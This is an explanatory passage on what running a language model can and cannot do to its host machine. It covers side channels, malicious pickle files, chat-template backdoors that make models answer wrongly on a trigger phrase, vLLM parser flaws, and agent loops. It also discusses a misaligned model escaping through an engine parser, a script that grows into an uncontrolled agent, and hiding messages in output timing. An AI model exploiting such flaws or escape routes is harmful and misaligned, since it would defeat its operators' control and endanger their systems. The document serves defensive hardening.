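Some research systems do change weights while they process a prompt. In *test-time training*, the engine treats the user's text as a small training set. It has the network predict each token of the text, compares the prediction with the token that actually follows, and adjusts some of the weights to make that token more likely. Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, write the basic update as

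$$W_t = W_{t-1} - \eta\, \nabla \ell_t(W_{t-1})$$

Here W is the weights, ℓ is the prediction error on the latest token, and η is a small number that sets the size of the update. The gradient ∇ℓ points in the direction in which the error grows fastest, so subtracting η times the gradient from W reduces the error.

The full method updates the weights once per batch of about 1,000 tokens, which is faster and more stable than updating after each token. Attention covers only the latest 8,000 tokens or so, and older tokens affect the output only through the weights. This keeps the time per new token constant as the text gets longer. With a context of 128,000 tokens, a model with 3 billion weights ran 2.7 times as fast as one that attended to the whole context. Only certain layers in the last quarter of the network change.

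Once the model has written a full batch of tokens, the engine trains on those too. This is an exception to the table above, because the model's own output now changes its later weights. But a training routine that the researchers added to the engine writes the new weights to one particular array in memory. The update involves no other files on the disk and no network connection. The weights file stays the same unless a programmer adds a step to save the new values.

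Researchers have since looked for versions that need less computation. Feng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *In-Place Test-Time Training*, update only one matrix in each block of the network, so that developers can add the method to existing models without training them from scratch. *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) replaces the repeated training steps with a formula that gives the update directly, before the model begins its answer. *Delayed Supervision for Test-Time Language Models* (2026) separates "fast weights", which change during use and apply to only one text, from the slow weights, which stay fixed after the original training.

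*Let's (not) just put things in Context* (2025) estimates that updating every weight once on a context of 100,000 tokens takes as much arithmetic as generating about 120,000 tokens. Such an update also makes the key-value cache useless, because the old keys and values no longer match the new weights. The paper's method therefore changes only a small part of the attention calculation and keeps the cache.

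In *online learning*, a developer keeps training a model on data from its use, such as conversations or the results of tasks. Again, a separate training program computes the new weights and saves them. If a service shared the updated weights among its customers, one person's text could affect another person's answers, which can't happen with fixed weights. Deployment A does neither kind of training.

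### Why the calculation has no side effects

The claim that inference alone can't act on the host rests on three premises.

1. A forward pass is arithmetic on arrays, made up of multiplications, additions and a few fixed functions.
2. To open a file, start a program or contact another computer, a process needs a system call, which is a request to the operating system. None of the arithmetic in a forward pass is a request of this kind.
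3. The engine around the network does make system calls, but its programmers fixed what they are for. The chosen tokens only supply text for the engine to send or store.

If all three premises hold, no sequence of tokens can change anything on the host beyond the items marked in the table. The second premise needs a small qualification, because the engine makes system calls to start each forward pass on the graphics card. The result of the forward pass doesn't affect the operations those calls request.

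The third premise is the weakest because it depends on the engine, and a flaw in that software could let a malicious file or input run other code. Chromium's *Security Guidelines for LLMs and other large models in Chrome* describes models in the abstract as layers of mathematical operations, but treats the software that runs them like any other code that might mishandle memory. It requires a model that processes complex, untrusted data such as images to run in a sandbox. It also requires Chrome's developers to treat the model's output as untrustworthy, because an attacker who controls the input may control the output.

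The argument holds however capable the model is. Suppose the user in deployment A asks the model to imitate a Linux terminal, then types a command that deletes the Documents folder and another that lists the remaining folders. A good model would reply with a list that omits Documents. It would have correctly predicted the commands' effect, but the real Documents folder would still be there. Even a network that could simulate any computer program perfectly would return only scores for the next token.

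### Dullien's view and the replies

Thomas Dullien, a security researcher who also writes as Halvar Flake, starts from the same facts. His post *A non-anthropomorphized view of LLMs* (2025), on the blog ADD / XOR / ROL, describes a text as a path through a space of words and a model as a function that gives probabilities for the next point on the path. He calls a model "a big recurrence equation that produces a new word" and says it stops when nobody runs it. He is baffled that intelligent people apply words such as "values" and "consciousness" to it.

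Dullien prefers to describe AI safety as a problem of probabilities. Anyone can use the product from the previous section to calculate how likely a given model is to write a particular text. Bounding the chance of a harmful answer would require adding up the probabilities of all harmful texts, but nobody knows how to specify those texts except by giving examples.

Critics reply that calling something a function puts no limit on its abilities. The brain obeys the laws of physics, and in principle one could write those laws as a function from one brain state to the next. The critics seem right, and their reply weakens Dullien's case against describing models in human terms, which can't rest on the word "function" alone. He also gives other reasons, including that nobody can put a probability on what a person will say next. But the reply doesn't contradict his view of what models can do, because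 he expects today's models to solve many more problems and thinks they may change the world as much as electrification did.

In *Why we should anthropomorphize LLMs*, Sean Goedecke accepts that models predict sequences of language and defends describing them in human terms as useful shorthand. He argues that developers train chat models to write as one consistent character would, so calling one model more obsequious than another describes a real difference in their text. He doesn't believe the models have an inner life, though he isn't certain.

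How good a model's output is and what the model can change on the host machine are separate questions. A chess program is a function from a position to a move, which leaves open how well it plays. Even a program that can beat the world champion can't push a wooden pawn across a table without a robot arm. Similarly, a better model in deployment A writes better shell commands, but its skill matters there mainly because the user may trust one and run it. When the same weights run behind a coding agent, their skill directly affects what happens on the laptop. Dullien makes much the same point about agents: "you have a randomized sequence generator fed into your shell, literally anything can happen".

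### What an observer can learn

The calculation doesn't act on other software, but it takes time, uses memory and produces traffic, and someone who measures these can learn about the text. Security researchers call this a side channel.

When a model runs on a provider's servers, the reply usually crosses the internet in small encrypted pieces as the model generates it. Encryption hides the words but not the size of each piece or the time between pieces. McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, tested whether an observer, such as an internet provider or someone on the same Wi-Fi, could recognise the topic of a conversation from these sizes and timings alone. They sent 28 models many versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, along with 11,716 unrelated questions, and trained classifiers on the traffic. For 17 of the models, the best classifier scored above 98% on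 a measure of how well it separated the target topic from everything else. Google's Gemini and Amazon's Nova models leaked less, with scores of about 71% to 84%.

The researchers then projected these results onto a case where only about one conversation in 10,000 concerns the topic. For 17 models, the observer could find 5% to 20% of the target conversations with no false alarms. Microsoft's own account of the work, *Whisper Leak* (2025), warns that such figures are projections from limited test data. It also reports that OpenAI, Mistral, Microsoft and xAI have deployed protections. OpenAI, for example, adds a random amount of extra text to each piece to disguise its length. McDonald and Bar Or tested three kinds of protection, and each reduced the leak without removing it.

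Speculative decoding can add to the problem, because the number of tokens that arrive together reveals how many of the draft model's guesses the engine kept. *When Speculation Spills Secrets* (2024) reports that an observer could use this pattern to tell which of a set of known questions a user had asked. The observer's accuracy reached 77.6% for the most resistant of four speculative decoding methods and nearly 100% for the least resistant.

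In deployment A the conversation doesn't cross the internet, but another program on the same computer may be able to observe it. *Detokenization Leaks* (Weiss, Konstantinov and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on the step where the engine turns each token's number back into text by looking it up in a table. Different tokens sit at different places in the table, so each lookup leaves a slightly different trace in the processor's cache, a small, fast memory that programs share. Without reading the engine's memory, the spying program detects when the engine runs the lookup code, measures which parts of the cache have changed, and passes the noisy results to a language model that reconstructs the likely text.

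The attack needs no special privileges, but the spying program has to run on the same processor core as the engine, and the attacker first has to collect examples from that engine. The attack recovered the meaning of outputs on a laptop and a desktop, and from OpenClaw, a popular agent that people run on their own machines. An earlier attack, *I Know What You Said* (2025), used a different table lookup near the start of the network, which exposes the user's prompt as well as the answer. A spying program that runs under the user's own account could often open the saved chats directly, so these methods matter most when the operating system blocks it from reading those files.

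In each of these cases, the observer supplies the equipment or program that collects information from the calculation, and the model gains no way to run a command. In principle, a model could hide a message in the length or timing of its text. That message could change something on the host only if a program already running there could decode it and act on it, and only within that program's privileges.

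### Checking deployment A

A user can test most of this without reading the engine's code. The simplest test is to download the model, turn off the Wi-Fi, unplug any network cable and continue the conversation. The chat page should still work, because the browser and the engine are on the same computer. If the answers stop, the model may be running on a company's servers, since some desktop programs offer local and remote models in the same menu, or the program may need a connection for something else, such as signing in. The test doesn't show what the program sends once the network is back, so it is worth checking the program's network connections too.

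A user can check whether a long conversation changed the weights by computing a checksum of the file before and after it. The Linux command `sha256sum` prints a checksum, which is a short code that depends on every byte of the file. The two codes should match. The user can also make the file read-only, but a process under the same account could undo that setting. A stronger test is to run the engine under a separate account that can read the model folder but not write to it. Mozilla's llamafile, which packages llama.cpp in a single program, has a `--confine-reads` option that restricts which files its server can read, as *cli arguments* describes.

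The operating system can also list the files and connections a process has open. On Linux and macOS, the command `lsof -p` followed by the process number does this, and on Windows, Resource Monitor gives similar information. Weiss and colleagues note that Ollama listens by default at 127.0.0.1:11434, where 127.0.0.1 always means the computer the program is running on and 11434 is the port number.

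| Entry | What it probably means |
|---|---|
| Weights file, open for reading | normal, though it may vanish from the list after loading |
| Software libraries and graphics card | normal |
| Listening at 127.0.0.1 | normal, because the chat page uses this address |
| Listening at 0.0.0.0 | other devices may be able to reach the engine |
| Connection to an outside address | a download, an update check, usage reporting or a remote model |
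| Personal document, open | an attached file, a tool or something wrong |
| Shell started by the engine | tools are on, or someone has exploited a flaw |

These lists are snapshots, so they can miss a file that a program opens and closes in a fraction of a second. On Linux, `strace` records system calls as a process makes them, including those that open files, connect to other computers and start programs, so it is a fairly direct way to test the argument about side effects. If the user starts it after the model has loaded and then asks several very different questions, the calls should follow the same pattern each time and differ mainly in number.

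Outside connections usually come from the engine itself, and the user can look up the address or turn off automatic updates to see whether the connection stops. A second process may also be harmless, because Ollama normally starts one to run the model. But a chat program without tools doesn't need to start a shell. A user who finds one should disconnect the computer from the network, stop the engine and check whether its settings allow tools before using it again.

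## Checking model files and inference software for flaws

The argument that inference has no side effects covers the arithmetic of a forward pass, but not the software that reads the weights file, builds the prompt, sorts the output and displays it. A bug in any of these steps can let data run as code. The Chromium project notes that most of this software is written in languages that don't guard against memory errors, and that it may include extra functions for reading complicated formats.

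Harm can come from whoever made the model file, whoever writes the prompt, or the model itself. The file's maker could be the model's developer or a stranger who repackaged the model. Text in the prompt could come from a user of the server or from the author of a web page that a program pastes in. The model could also produce harmful output without anyone asking for it, by accident or because of its training. Each source of harm calls for different protection. For example, downloading only from a trusted developer helps against a malicious file, but not against a stranger who can send requests to the server.

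Publicly known flaws usually have a CVE number (short for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) and a severity score from 0 to 10. Scores of 9 and above count as critical.

### Weights files that run code

A program saves a trained network by writing the network's arrays of numbers to disk in a form that another program can rebuild. For years the usual method was pickle, a part of the programming language Python that can save almost any object in a running program. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* calls it the default format for weights in PyTorch, a widely used library for building neural networks.

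A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object, which the loader carries out one at a time. Typical instructions are to make a list, put these numbers in it, find the function with this name, and call it with these values. Calling functions is useful for rebuilding complicated objects, but by default the loader doesn't restrict which functions a file can name. A malicious file can therefore name one that starts a program, which then runs with the privileges of whoever loaded the file. This happens before the first forward pass, so the user doesn't need to type a prompt, and the model may work normally afterwards. Python's official *pickle* documentation includes the warning "Only unpickle data you trust."

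The harm here comes from whoever made the file. Programmers can reduce the risk by restricting the loader to a short list of functions. They can also use a format that contains no instructions, such as JSON, a plain-text format for numbers, text and lists. According to Python's documentation, loading untrusted JSON doesn't in itself create this kind of flaw.

Hugging Face scans pickle files and shows visitors which functions each file imports. This helps, but a clean scan is weak evidence that a file is safe. CyberScoop's *Hugging Face platform continues to be plagued by vulnerable pickles* reports that the security company ReversingLabs found two malicious models the site's scanner had missed. A ReversingLabs researcher explained that the scanner and the loader treat a file differently, so the loader can run code the scanner never examined. Hugging Face removed the models soon after the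 report.

Hugging Face also developed a replacement called safetensors, which avoids the problem because the format contains no instructions and has no way to name a function and call it. Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* describes the format as a JSON header of at most 100 MB followed by the raw numbers. The header lists each array's name, number type, shape and position. The loader reads the header, checks that each array has the right size (4,096 by 4,096 numbers at two bytes each must fill exactly 33,554,432 bytes), and copies the numbers into memory.

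PyTorch's *Safetensors* claims that loading such a file "cannot run arbitrary code on your machine". That is true of the format's design, but in practice it also depends on the loader, because a program that mishandled a wrong size in the header could overwrite its own memory. For this reason Hugging Face, working with the research group EleutherAI and the company Stability AI, paid for an outside review of the safetensors library. The security firm Trail of Bits did the review and published it as Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues (2023), *EleutherAI, Hugging Face Safetensors Library Security Assessment*. In EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default*, the sponsors cited the results as grounds for making safetensors their default format.

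In April 2026, safetensors moved to the PyTorch Foundation, a non-profit that looks after several open-source AI projects. Linux Foundation's *PyTorch Foundation Announces Safetensors as Newest Contributed Project* (2026) quotes the PyTorch Foundation's technical chief calling safetensors a de facto standard for sharing open-weight models. But older models in pickle format remain online, often in files ending in .bin, .pt or .pth.

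A file that stores only arrays can still contain a bad model. If a developer trained a network to give wrong medical advice, safetensors would store its weights like any others. The format protects the machine that loads the file, but the user still has to judge the model's answers.

### Code that comes with the weights

A model on Hugging Face usually comes as a folder containing the weights, a vocabulary, a configuration file with details such as the number of layers, and sometimes Python files. Developers add Python when their network has a new design that the standard libraries don't support yet.

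Hugging Face's own library and vLLM can download and run this Python only if the user turns on an option called "trust remote code". With the option on, the array-only weights no longer protect the host, because the publisher's bundled code can do whatever the user's account can do. Someone who needs such a model can read the code first and limit the download to the version they read, since the publisher could change the files later. The option is unnecessary for most popular models because the engines already support them.

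A flaw in an engine can also weaken this protection, as CVE-2026-41523 did in vLLM in 2026. It involved the step in which vLLM loads a model's activation function, a simple fixed function that a network applies between its multiplications. vLLM's developers had protected this step with an assert, a line of code that stops the program if some condition is false. Programmers mainly use asserts to catch their own mistakes during development, and Python skips them all, including this security check, when run in "optimized mode", which is meant to save time.

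According to NVD, the US government's vulnerability database, all versions of vLLM before 0.22.0 had a flaw that let an attacker run code on the server by publishing a malicious model on Hugging Face. The attacker needed no account on the server, but someone had to load the model there. OSV's *CVE-2026-41523* (2026), an entry in a database of flaws in open-source software, gives the flaw a high severity score of 7.5. The score would have been higher if the attack had not depended on a particular Python setting and on someone choosing to load the model.

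The people at risk were those who loaded models from strangers. A weights file containing only arrays wouldn't necessarily have protected them, because the flaw was in a different loading step. NVD also lists several Red Hat products as affected, so an organisation could have had the flaw without installing vLLM itself.

### Chat templates

A chat template adds the markers that separate the user's messages from the model's replies. It is a small program, usually written in the Jinja2 language, with conditions and loops. It can also add tool descriptions or switch a reasoning mode on and off. It runs on every request, including in deployment A.

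GGUF, the format that llama.cpp uses, stores the chat template in the same file as the weights. Model developers often publish only the full-size weights, and volunteers then make the compressed GGUF files that people run at home. Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, counted more than 1.8 million GGUF files on Hugging Face in April 2026, containing 3,130 different templates. Someone who downloads a compressed Llama model may trust Meta while running a template that a stranger has edited.

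Templates can cause harm by running code on the host or by adding hidden instructions to the prompt. A flaw found in 2024 in llama-cpp-python, a package for using llama.cpp from Python, allowed templates to run code on the host because the package didn't sandbox them. Restricting what a template can do fixes that problem, but it doesn't prevent hidden instructions, because templates need to add text to the prompt to work.

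Fogel and colleagues at the security firm Pillar Security and at Fujitsu tested how much a hidden instruction in a model's template could change its answers. They used 18 open-weight models with between 1 billion and 72 billion parameters and did not change the weights. For each model, they compared the original template with one that added an instruction to give wrong answers only when the user's message contained a certain phrase. They asked 500 factual questions with each template, both with and without the phrase, for a total of 36,000 answers.

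When the altered template and the phrase were both present, average accuracy fell from 0.896 to 0.148, and the wrong answers were fluent and plausible. Accuracy fell from 0.894 to 0.092 for the Llama models and fell least for the Qwen models, from 0.914 to 0.253. In the other conditions, accuracy stayed within about 0.017 of the original on average, so a user who tried out the model with ordinary questions would probably have noticed nothing.

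The researchers repeated the experiment with three of the models on llama.cpp, Ollama, vLLM and SGLang, and the results differed by less than 5% on average. This is expected, since all four engines run the same template before the network receives any input. Hugging Face's automatic scans didn't flag the altered files. The experiment shows a weakness in how people share models, but it doesn't measure how common altered templates are.

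The harm comes from whoever repackaged the file. In deployment A, the result is still only text on a screen, although the user may believe it. A user can compare the template in the downloaded file with the one the original developer published. llama.cpp's server can also use a template from a separate file instead of the bundled one.

### A parser that ran arguments as code

Deployment B, the server that parses tool calls, adds a parser between the model and the user. The model writes everything as text, so if it calls a function to book a table for four people, the number arrives as the character "4". The parser has to convert each argument into the type the function requires, such as a number, a list or a piece of text. The program that sends the request normally supplies those types along with the function's description.

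In July 2025 vLLM gained a parser for Qwen3-Coder, an open-weight programming model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The parser passed the text of any argument with an unrecognized type to `eval`, a Python function that runs text as Python code. Given "[1, 2, 3]", `eval` returns a list of three numbers, but given "2 + 3" it calculates the sum and returns 5. Python's `literal_eval` function would have handled the list and refused anything that calls a function.

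The flaw became CVE-2025-9141. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2014* (2026) lists three conditions that all had to hold:

1. The operator had turned on automatic tool calling.
2. The operator had chosen the Qwen3-Coder parser.
3. The type of an argument was missing or one that the parser didn't recognise.

Anyone with access to the server could then run code on it by getting the model to write that code as a tool argument. The harm came from whoever sent the prompt, though in principle a model could also have written such an argument unprompted. Of the flaws covered here, this one comes closest to giving a model power over its inference host. The server in deployment B isn't supposed to run any function, but this flaw let the code run on the inference host before the calling program had received anything.

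Red Hat's *CVE-2025-9141* scores the flaw 8.8 and rates it important rather than critical because the attacker needed valid login details. Under the standard scoring formula, the same flaw would score 9.8 if no login were required. The higher score is more relevant to an operator whose server doesn't require a password or key.

Only versions 0.10.0 and 0.10.1 had the flaw, and version 0.10.1.1 fixed it. Wiz's *CVE-2025-9141* dates both the public announcement and the fix to 20 August 2025, about a month after the parser joined vLLM. GitLab's *CVE-2025-9141* (2025) appeared the next day, but the Python community's list of advisories, which OSV republishes, didn't add an entry until July 2026, nearly a year after the fix.

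Deployment B as described uses Llama 3.1 8B with a parser for Llama's format, so this flaw would not have affected it. But a user who switched to Qwen3-Coder that August would have met the second condition just by choosing the matching parser, as the documentation advises.

### Parsers and requests that stop a server

A parser can also do damage without running any code. CVE-2025-48887 affected vLLM versions from 0.6.4 up to, but not including, 0.9.0. The flaw was in a parser for models that write their tool calls in the style of Python. The parser looked for calls with a regular expression, a compact pattern for searching text, that had many nested optional and repeating parts.

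Such patterns can match the same text in many ways, and when a match fails, the search may go back and try them all. If each extra character doubles the number of ways, 30 characters give about a billion, so a short piece of text can keep the processor busy long enough to make the server unusable. AVID, a database of AI flaws, scores this flaw 6.5 because it could make the service unavailable but couldn't read or change data. As with the Qwen3-Coder parser, anyone who could send requests could cause the harm through the model's output.

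Servers that process several users' requests together normally keep the contents separate, but Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) also found cases where they didn't, in *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing*. They built a fuzzer, a program that tests software by sending it many varied inputs, and ran it on vLLM and SGLang for eight hours each, varying the timing and overlap of ordinary, valid requests. It found 15 potential vulnerabilities, and the engines' developers confirmed 10 of them. Two received CVE numbers.

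Seven of the confirmed flaws mixed up stored results between requests, so one user's text could affect another user's answer. In one such case, a model confidently gave a value that came from someone else's request. Another flaw made other users wait 1,361 times as long for the first token of their replies, then stopped their answers. A third crashed the server. These flaws let one user of a shared server harm the others, but none of these types of failure gives the sender a way to run code on the host. A person using deployment A alone would have little reason to worry about them.

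### Answers that become part of a web page

The last program to handle an answer is the one that displays it. Chat models often write in Markdown, a notation that, for example, marks a bold word with two asterisks on each side. The chat page converts this into HTML, the language of web pages, so the browser can show headings, tables and links.

HTML can also contain scripts, which are small programs that run in the browser. A chat page that inserted a model's answer without filtering it would run any script in that answer. The browser would normally keep the script away from the user's files, but the script could read whatever the page can read, such as earlier conversations, and send it elsewhere. Even without scripts, if a page automatically loads pictures from addresses in an answer, the model's output determines which servers the browser contacts.

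In this case, the text might come from an altered template, from a web page that the user asked the model to summarise, or from the model on its own. Chromium's rule that model output is untrustworthy applies to all three. Chrome's developers must either process the output in a sandbox or restrict it to simple types such as a list of numbers.

A harmless way to check a chat page is to ask the model to reply with the HTML for a button. The page should show the code as text. If a working button appears in the conversation, the page is treating answers as live HTML. Some chat programs do this on purpose in a preview window, which is fine as long as the window can't reach the rest of the page. Command-line chat programs have a similar problem because terminals treat certain character sequences as commands, such as changing colours or moving the cursor, so the program should filter them out.

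### How attractive a target the engine is

Most advice on running models safely concerns the tools, but some writers on AI safety argue that the inference engine deserves more attention. A server that runs a leading model has powerful hardware, holds the weights and may have privileged connections to other machines in the data centre. Its software has to parse the model's output, and the format differs between model families. Developers are under pressure to make the software fast and to support new models quickly. The Qwen3-Coder parser shows that a serious mistake can get through under these conditions. Many open-weight models also run on new versions of these engines that few people have examined.

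The argument may become stronger as models get better at finding software flaws and as developers use them to write parts of the engines. In a Harvard preprint, *Inference-Engine Fingerprinting Attacks are Practical*, Radway, Cheng and colleagues (2026) also argue that inference engines are an attractive target for a misaligned model and need more protection.

Critics answer that programmers already know how to make parsers safe. Text that visitors typed into website forms once ran as database commands, for example, and software libraries now keep such text separate from the commands. Someone could go further and prove that a parser is a pure function, meaning that it returns a value and changes nothing else. But engines are mostly written in Python and C++, which don't check this automatically, so a proof would require very careful reading or a rewrite of the parser in another language.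 Parsers also still have flaws decades after programmers learned how to avoid them, so these methods evidently aren't used everywhere.

Another objection is that a model may never need to attack its engine, because a company that lets it write software, run experiments and manage security has already given it broad access. Others doubt that a model would know about a suitable flaw or have a reason to use it. They also point out that large services may do the parsing on different machines from the ones that hold the weights.

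The objections make a model less likely to break out through a parser, but they are weak reasons not to check parsers. An engine has to handle text from strangers anyway, and protecting it from a malicious user also protects it from a malicious model. The same update to vLLM would have stopped attacks from either one. For someone running a small model at home, the realistic dangers are a bad model file and an outdated program.

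### Five checks before running a model

A user can do the following checks in order. The first two come before loading anything, because a malicious file can cause damage as it loads.

The first step is to choose a format that stores only arrays, such as safetensors. GGUF also stores its weights as plain arrays, but its header carries a template. If a model is available only as a pickle file, it is safer to look for a converted copy from a reputable publisher than to convert it on a computer that holds private files, because converting it requires loading it.

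The second precaution is to avoid bundled code by leaving "trust remote code" off, looking for Python files in the download, and comparing the chat template with the original developer's.

The third precaution is to use a current version of the engine. For vLLM, version 0.22.0 or later contains the fixes for all three CVEs described above. Long use doesn't make an old version safe. Version 0.9.2, for example, came after the fix for the slow regular expression and before the Qwen3-Coder parser, but it still had the loading flaw from 2026.

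The fourth check is to separate the parser from the weights. The engine can return the raw text and leave another program to extract the tool calls, ideally one running on another machine or under an account that can't open the model folder or private documents. A separate process under the same account gives much less protection. This check takes more work than the others and matters mainly for servers that other people can use.

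Fifth, run the engine without network access. After the download, an engine on one computer needs to receive requests and answer them, but it has no need to open connections to the outside. Radway and colleagues note that neither vLLM nor llama.cpp sandboxes itself. llama.cpp's developers advise running untrusted models in an isolated environment such as a container or a virtual machine, and vLLM's leave it to the operator to restrict access and privileges. These measures also help against flaws that nobody has found yet. (Sandboxes for agents are a larger subject, because an agent needs some access in order to be useful.)

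| Check | A: local chat | B: tool-call server |
|---|---|---|
| Array-only format | GGUF file from the developer or a well-known converter | safetensors files |
| No bundled code | compare the template in the GGUF file with the developer's | same, and leave "trust remote code" off |
| Current version | update llama.cpp or Ollama | vLLM 0.22.0 or later |
| Parser separated from the weights | no tool calls to parse, but check that the chat page doesn't run HTML | extract calls in the calling program or under a restricted account |
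| No network access | keep the local address and block outgoing connections | accept requests only from the calling program and block outgoing connections |

In deployment A, the first two checks matter most, because the user is normally the only person sending prompts and the model file comes from someone else. Deployment B also needs the last three once other people can send it requests or the calling program includes web pages in its prompts. If the operator later switches models, the parser usually changes too, and the new parser's known flaws are worth looking up before the server is restarted.

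## Turning the model's text into actions

A model without tools can still affect a computer if a person copies its text into a program that acts on it. Suppose the user of deployment A, the local chat model, asks how to clear temporary files out of the Downloads folder, and the model suggests a shell command:

```
find ~/Downloads -name "*.tmp" -delete
```

This line does nothing in the chat window. When the user pastes it into a terminal and presses Enter, the shell starts the program `find`, which deletes every file in the folder whose name ends in .tmp. Because the user ran the command, it has the privileges of their account.

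The user also has to judge whether to run a command, which is hard for someone who can't read shell commands. For example, `find` processes its instructions from left to right. If the model had put `-delete` before `-name "*.tmp"`, the command would have deleted everything in the folder, and a beginner would probably have found it just as plausible. A command that starts with `sudo` is riskier because it normally runs with an administrator's privileges.

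If a command fails, the model has no information about the failure until the user copies the error message into the chat. A user who pastes commands into a terminal and errors into the chat is doing by hand what a harness does automatically.

### A script that calls the model

The essay *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* (2022), by a user of the forum LessWrong who writes as Veedrac, starts from a similar situation. It imagines a text predictor that is much better than the models of its time but has no wants, no memory between answers and no information about the machine it runs on. The user asks for the best way to get lots of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model recommends buying them online. When the user asks for a better way, the model replies with a short shell script that does the following:

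1. It asks the model for a list of ideas.
2. For each idea, it asks the model in a separate query for code that carries the idea out.
3. It runs that code immediately.

Each query also explains how to query the model, so the programs that come back can call it again.

In the story, the user reads the script and decides not to run it. Veedrac then describes what might have happened if the user had run it. The script might have crashed, or it might have placed many online orders. In the worst case, some of the programs write improved versions of the script, start to record their results in a database, shut down the less organised programs, and grow into a system that kills everyone. The model never wants anything. It outputs the script because training made it good at finding answers that work, and a program that keeps trying ideas is one such answer.

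The first half of this argument holds up well. The script's goal and its routine for pursuing it are both in a few lines of ordinary code outside the weights, so someone can build an agent around a model that isn't itself an agent. This was more surprising in 2022 than it is now, when companies sell coding agents that combine a model with this kind of loop.

The second half requires someone to run the script on a machine with a command that reaches the model. Veedrac notes that the model made up the name `./query-model`, so on most computers the script would fail at once. The account also needs whatever the ideas require, such as a saved payment card or a logged-in email program, and the code has to work without anyone correcting it. The printed script misspells a variable name, so every request for code would arrive without the idea it was meant to carry out. On a home computer with a small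 model, the likely result is a screen of error messages. A developer with a strong model and a cloud account could meet all these conditions in an afternoon, but growth into something unstoppable would still depend on the model's abilities and on how well other people had protected their machines. The essay supports that last step with a story and an analogy with evolution, and doesn't test it.

Veedrac also considers the opposite lesson from the ending, that a model without goals is much safer because nothing in the story pushes the user to run the script. A system trying to get the script run would be harder to refuse.

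How much harder is uncertain, but there is good evidence that current models can change people's minds in text conversations. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The AI moved them 8.2 points further than ordinary members of the public did and 4.6 points further than elite debaters, who had prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The advantage seems to come from volume, because the AI did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching when it was limited to the debaters' typing speed and message length. In another experiment, participants could give part of a £1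 bonus to charity. The AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence, and professional fundraisers raised it by 6.6 pence. The effects on opinions faded from 12.9 points to 1.9 within five to ten months. None of the persuaders tried to get a participant to run a command, which many people would treat with more suspicion than an opinion. But pasting a command takes seconds, so the effect wouldn't need to last.

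### The agent loop

A harness makes the person in the middle unnecessary. Codex, the coding agent in Bolin's account, works through a loop that looks like this in simplified form:

```
prompt = instructions + tool_list + environment + user_request
repeat:
    response = run_inference(prompt)
    append(prompt, response)
    if response contains no tool call: stop
    result = run_tool(response.tool_call)
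    append(prompt, result)
show(response.message)
```

The token-by-token loop described earlier runs inside `run_inference`, on the third line. That call may generate thousands of tokens, but it doesn't change any files on the laptop. The model's text can change them only at the sixth line, where the harness runs the tool.

Before the first round, Codex fills the prompt with the tool list, general instructions, a description of the sandbox, the current folder and then the user's request. Bolin's sample list has four tools: the shell, one for updating the agent's plan, a web search and a weather forecast. They look alike in the prompt, but the shell starts processes on the laptop, OpenAI's servers supply the web search, and the forecast comes from a separate program the user added.

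A single request from the user can lead to hundreds of rounds, each with a longer prompt than the last. The loop ends when the model produces a plain message, and the harness then waits for the user to type something. (Harnesses usually have other ways to stop as well, such as a key that interrupts the agent.)

### One task in deployment C

Bolin illustrates the loop with the task of adding a diagram to a project's README, the file that introduces the project to newcomers. The table follows this task through deployment C, the coding agent on the laptop. Bolin gives the messages for most of the steps but omits the edit, which steps 7 and 8 fill in.

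| Step | What happens | Machine | Privileges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | User types "Add an architecture diagram to the README.md" | laptop | user's own |
| 2 | Codex adds the instructions, the tool list and the current folder, `/Users/mbolin/code/codex5`, and sends the prompt | laptop | user's account |
| 3 | Server converts the prompt into tokens and runs the model | provider | provider's account, with no access to the laptop |
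| 4 | Server returns a reasoning item and a call to `shell` with the command `cat README.md` | provider | provider's account |
| 5 | Codex starts `cat`, which prints the file | laptop | user's account, within the sandbox |
| 6 | Codex adds the call and the file's text to the prompt and sends it again | laptop | user's account |
| 7 | Model runs again, and the server returns a command that writes the diagram into the file | provider | provider's account |
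| 8 | Codex runs the command and the file changes | laptop | user's account, within the sandbox |
| 9 | Codex sends the result, and the server returns the message "I added a diagram to explain the client/server architecture." | both | as in steps 6 and 7 |
| 10 | Codex shows the message and waits | laptop | user's account |

Codex opens every connection to the provider's server, which only responds and never logs in to the laptop. If the user unplugged the network between steps 4 and 5, Codex could still run `cat README.md`, because it would already have the text of the command. It would then fail at step 6, when it tried to send the result.

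The reasoning item in step 4 contains a readable summary and an encrypted version of the reasoning. Codex can't decrypt the second part but sends it back with the next request. The provider's server decrypts it, so the model can continue from its earlier reasoning without the provider having to store the conversation.

In Bolin's example the user then complains that the diagram is missing the bike shed. Codex adds this message to everything that came before, including the text of the README, and the loop starts again.

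### How a model learns to write tool calls

Language models could use tools before developers trained them specifically for it. In 2022, Yao and colleagues introduced ReAct, a method that prompts the model with a few worked examples, each alternating between a line of reasoning, an action such as a search, and the result. The model continues the pattern, and a program reads the action lines and carries them out. In 2023, Schick and colleagues trained a model called Toolformer. They had a model insert calls to tools such as a calculator or a search engine into ordinary text, ran the calls, and kept the ones whose results made the following words easier to predict. Training on the text with these calls put the skill into the model's weights. In June 2023, OpenAI added function calling to its models, which let a developer describe a function in a request and get back the function's name and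 arguments in a fixed format.

Developers now normally train models on large collections of tool calls. According to *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* (2026), earlier research trained models to imitate examples, and the Search-R1 project was the first to have models learn tool use over several steps by trial and reward. Laskar, Fu and TN (2026), in *SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?*, compared the two approaches on six sizes of the open-weight model Qwen3, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters.

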